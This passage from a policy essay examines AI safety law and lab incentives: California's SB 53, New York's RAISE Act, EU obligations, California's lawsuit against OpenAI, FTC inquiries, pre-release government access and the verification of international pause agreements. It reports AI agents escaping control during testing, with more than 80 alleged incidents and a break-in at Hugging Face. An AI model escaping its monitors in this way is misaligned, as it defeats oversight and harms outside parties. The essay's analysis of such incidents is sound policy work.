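The first dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of such a promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It believed the model lacked that ability but acknowledged having no definitive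 test for it. Because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, the law gives labs a reason to write vaguely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March copied most of California's requirements. Large labs must also register with a new state office and pay toward its costs. The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

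In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Published framework | Published framework | Under the code, a framework sent to the EU's AI Office |
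| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Required safety spending | None | None | Under the code, "appropriate" resources, with no amount |

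The code comes closest to a spending rule, because the resources it lists include staff, money and computing power. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is the basic idea of the capability rule, but the legislature gave no formula for it.

Both state laws were stricter in earlier versions. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a lab made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier draft of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis. New York lawmakers dropped a yearly audit requirement and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

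A lab could make a safety budget enforceable in California by writing it into its framework. If OpenAI had put its 20 percent pledge there and clearly defined the total, the attorney general could have fined it for falling short. SB 53 also protects employees who manage catastrophic risks if they report violations to the state, whereas Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team relied on anonymity.

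But the fines are too small to enforce such a budget. Cedar, the hypothetical lab with modest aims and strong models, would save $400 million a year by spending 5 percent on safety instead of 25. California would have to prove 400 separate violations to fine it that much. The EU could fine a lab with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, but the Commission would first have to show that the lab had breached a duty, and a duty to provide "appropriate" resources is hard to breach.

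The state laws may not last either. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. According to Cooley, the White House has also urged Congress to override such laws.

### How a safety statement becomes a liability

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face, using laws that long predate modern AI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on California's ban on public nuisances. SB 53's reporting duty may not have covered the break-in, because the law generally requires labs to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

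In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. California courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to show that any customer relied on it. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's assurances were a misleading business practice, in addition to the security failure.

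California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

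The possible fine depends on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and California has sued both OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million people who had seen a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order changes. An order could matter more than a fine, since a judge could require specific safeguards and punish the company for ignoring them.

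Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. Four advocacy groups seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law, but they can sue when the attorney general doesn't.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has comparable authority over unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under this authority, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines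 if the company violates it. A lab can change its own safety policy without outside approval, but the agency or a court would have to agree to lift an order.

### Do these cases teach labs to promise less?

A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from these cases that it should say less about safety, because deception law puts the greatest risk on the statements that are most informative to outsiders. A broad statement of purpose has some protection, though not complete protection, because courts often treat vague praise of one's own products as mere salesmanship. In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" among the assurances it calls false, PPC Land reports. But a promise of 20 percent of a defined stock of chips by a certain date would be much easier to disprove.

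Current law limits this effect. SB 53 requires large labs in California to publish a framework, so they can't stay entirely silent. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects an honest forecast that turns out wrong. And a lab can create a public nuisance without promising anything, so California could have brought its nuisance claim against OpenAI even if the company had never mentioned safety.

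None of this rewards a lab for making a more demanding promise. Lawmakers could require every large lab to report the same figures, such as its safety share and the number of times it lost control of an agent, so that no lab could lower its legal risk by disclosing less than its competitors. New York's new office might be able to do this without another law, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

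### What directors must do

A lab's legal form affects who can object when it neglects safety. Delaware law makes directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests but doesn't say how much weight each should get. Courts accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

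Only stockholders can sue to enforce this balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent. Members of the public whom an unsafe model might harm can't sue under this law. In practice, the legal form protects directors who want to spend more on safety than some stockholders would like, but it does little to make reluctant directors spend more.

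OpenAI's 2025 agreements with Delaware and California go further, because they require its directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. State officials can press the company to honor those terms. But the agreements don't specify how much compute must go to safety, so directors who considered only the mission could still decide that 6 percent was enough, or that 25 percent was.

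The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions it had secured ensured "safety will be prioritized". Just over a year later, the state sued the company and the foundation for allegedly putting growth ahead of safety. If the state is right, a duty to consider the mission did not secure adequate monitoring, even though the nonprofit's safety committee could halt releases. The July agents were running in tests, and the committee's power over public releases affects tests only indirectly.

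### Government access before release

Federal officials can put more immediate pressure on labs by intervening in model releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

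Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The order itself doesn't require a lab to get permission, which counts against that description. But any lab that watched Anthropic lose two products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate, because weeks without a leading product can cost far more than California's maximum fine.

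A formal license would normally at least come with published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. A lab can't plan its safety spending around a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are judging safety or something else.

Giving officials access to a model just before release also leaves little time to change a lab's safety budget. Officials can find a serious flaw in thirty days, but a lab can rarely complete new research on it in that time. The lab's staff may also have been using the model for months by then. Requiring access when a lab first uses a model internally would give both officials and the lab more time.

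### Verification and the agreement clock

Commitments about compute are among the easier ones to check, because a lab can't hide a large training run without also hiding many chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center and compare the lab's logs with its electricity use. But it is hard for them to tell what a job was for, and they may miss an undeclared data center.

As a lab grows, it can also hide more compute within a constant audit error rate. If a lab with 100,000 chips doubled its compute every six months, the 6,000 chips it could hide within Larsen and Dean's error rate would become 24,000 a year later.

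*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a related problem in agreements between countries. In its model, a follower is six months behind a leader and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's methods. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but each country keeps adding chips, so the later the follower secretly restarts, the faster it catches up.

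The time available to detect and answer a secret restart is the *response window*. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race, which follows if the other side discovers the cheating in time. If *p* is the chance of discovery, cheating doesn't pay when:

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

This requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. If inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so they need:

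*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, they can afford a monitoring rate of at most 0.056 a month.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed per month | Can the countries afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 | Just |
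| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

If the countries kept the first row's monitoring for two years, their chance of catching a cheat in time would fall from 32 percent to about 17 percent. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. A verified commitment by both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because each would gain more from cooperating.

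The payoffs are invented, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. The result also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first after restarting. A 32 percent chance of detection may deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but it leaves a 68 percent chance that cheating succeeds.

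The general argument depends much less on those numbers. If chips keep accumulating, a violation becomes dangerous sooner, so a fixed inspection schedule gets weaker every month. To compensate, the parties can inspect more often, respond faster or limit the growth of compute. A domestic quota has the same weakness, since a lab could do more with a hidden tenth of its chips between this year's audits than between last year's. Regulators should therefore write a tightening schedule into the rule at the start, when the labs still have little reason to fight it.

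### Who benefits from the rules

Leading labs could also support strict rules because the rules would hurt competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. Anthropic also has political influence. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it backs Public First, a group that recently gave another $3 million to a political committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

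Industry money has also gone toward discouraging regulation. Hashim and Irwin describe one such effort, Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The industry doesn't agree that strict rules would help it.

A rule's design determines whether it protects large labs from smaller competitors. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small competitor avoids most of them. If labs must spend a set share of their budgets on safety, small labs also spend less. Fixed costs are harder on small labs. A $20 million outside audit would equal 1 percent of Alder's $2 billion in research compute spending, but 20 percent for a lab that spends $100 million. Regulators could charge for audits in proportion to compute, or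 pay for them with a levy on the largest labs, much as New York will fund its new office.

Open-weight models are a harder case because a lab can't monitor every user or withdraw the model once it has published the weights. Requiring some safeguards would therefore effectively ban the release. A ban would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, but it could still be justified if the model could do serious harm. The decision should depend on the model's measured capabilities, with thresholds set by someone other than the lab's competitors.
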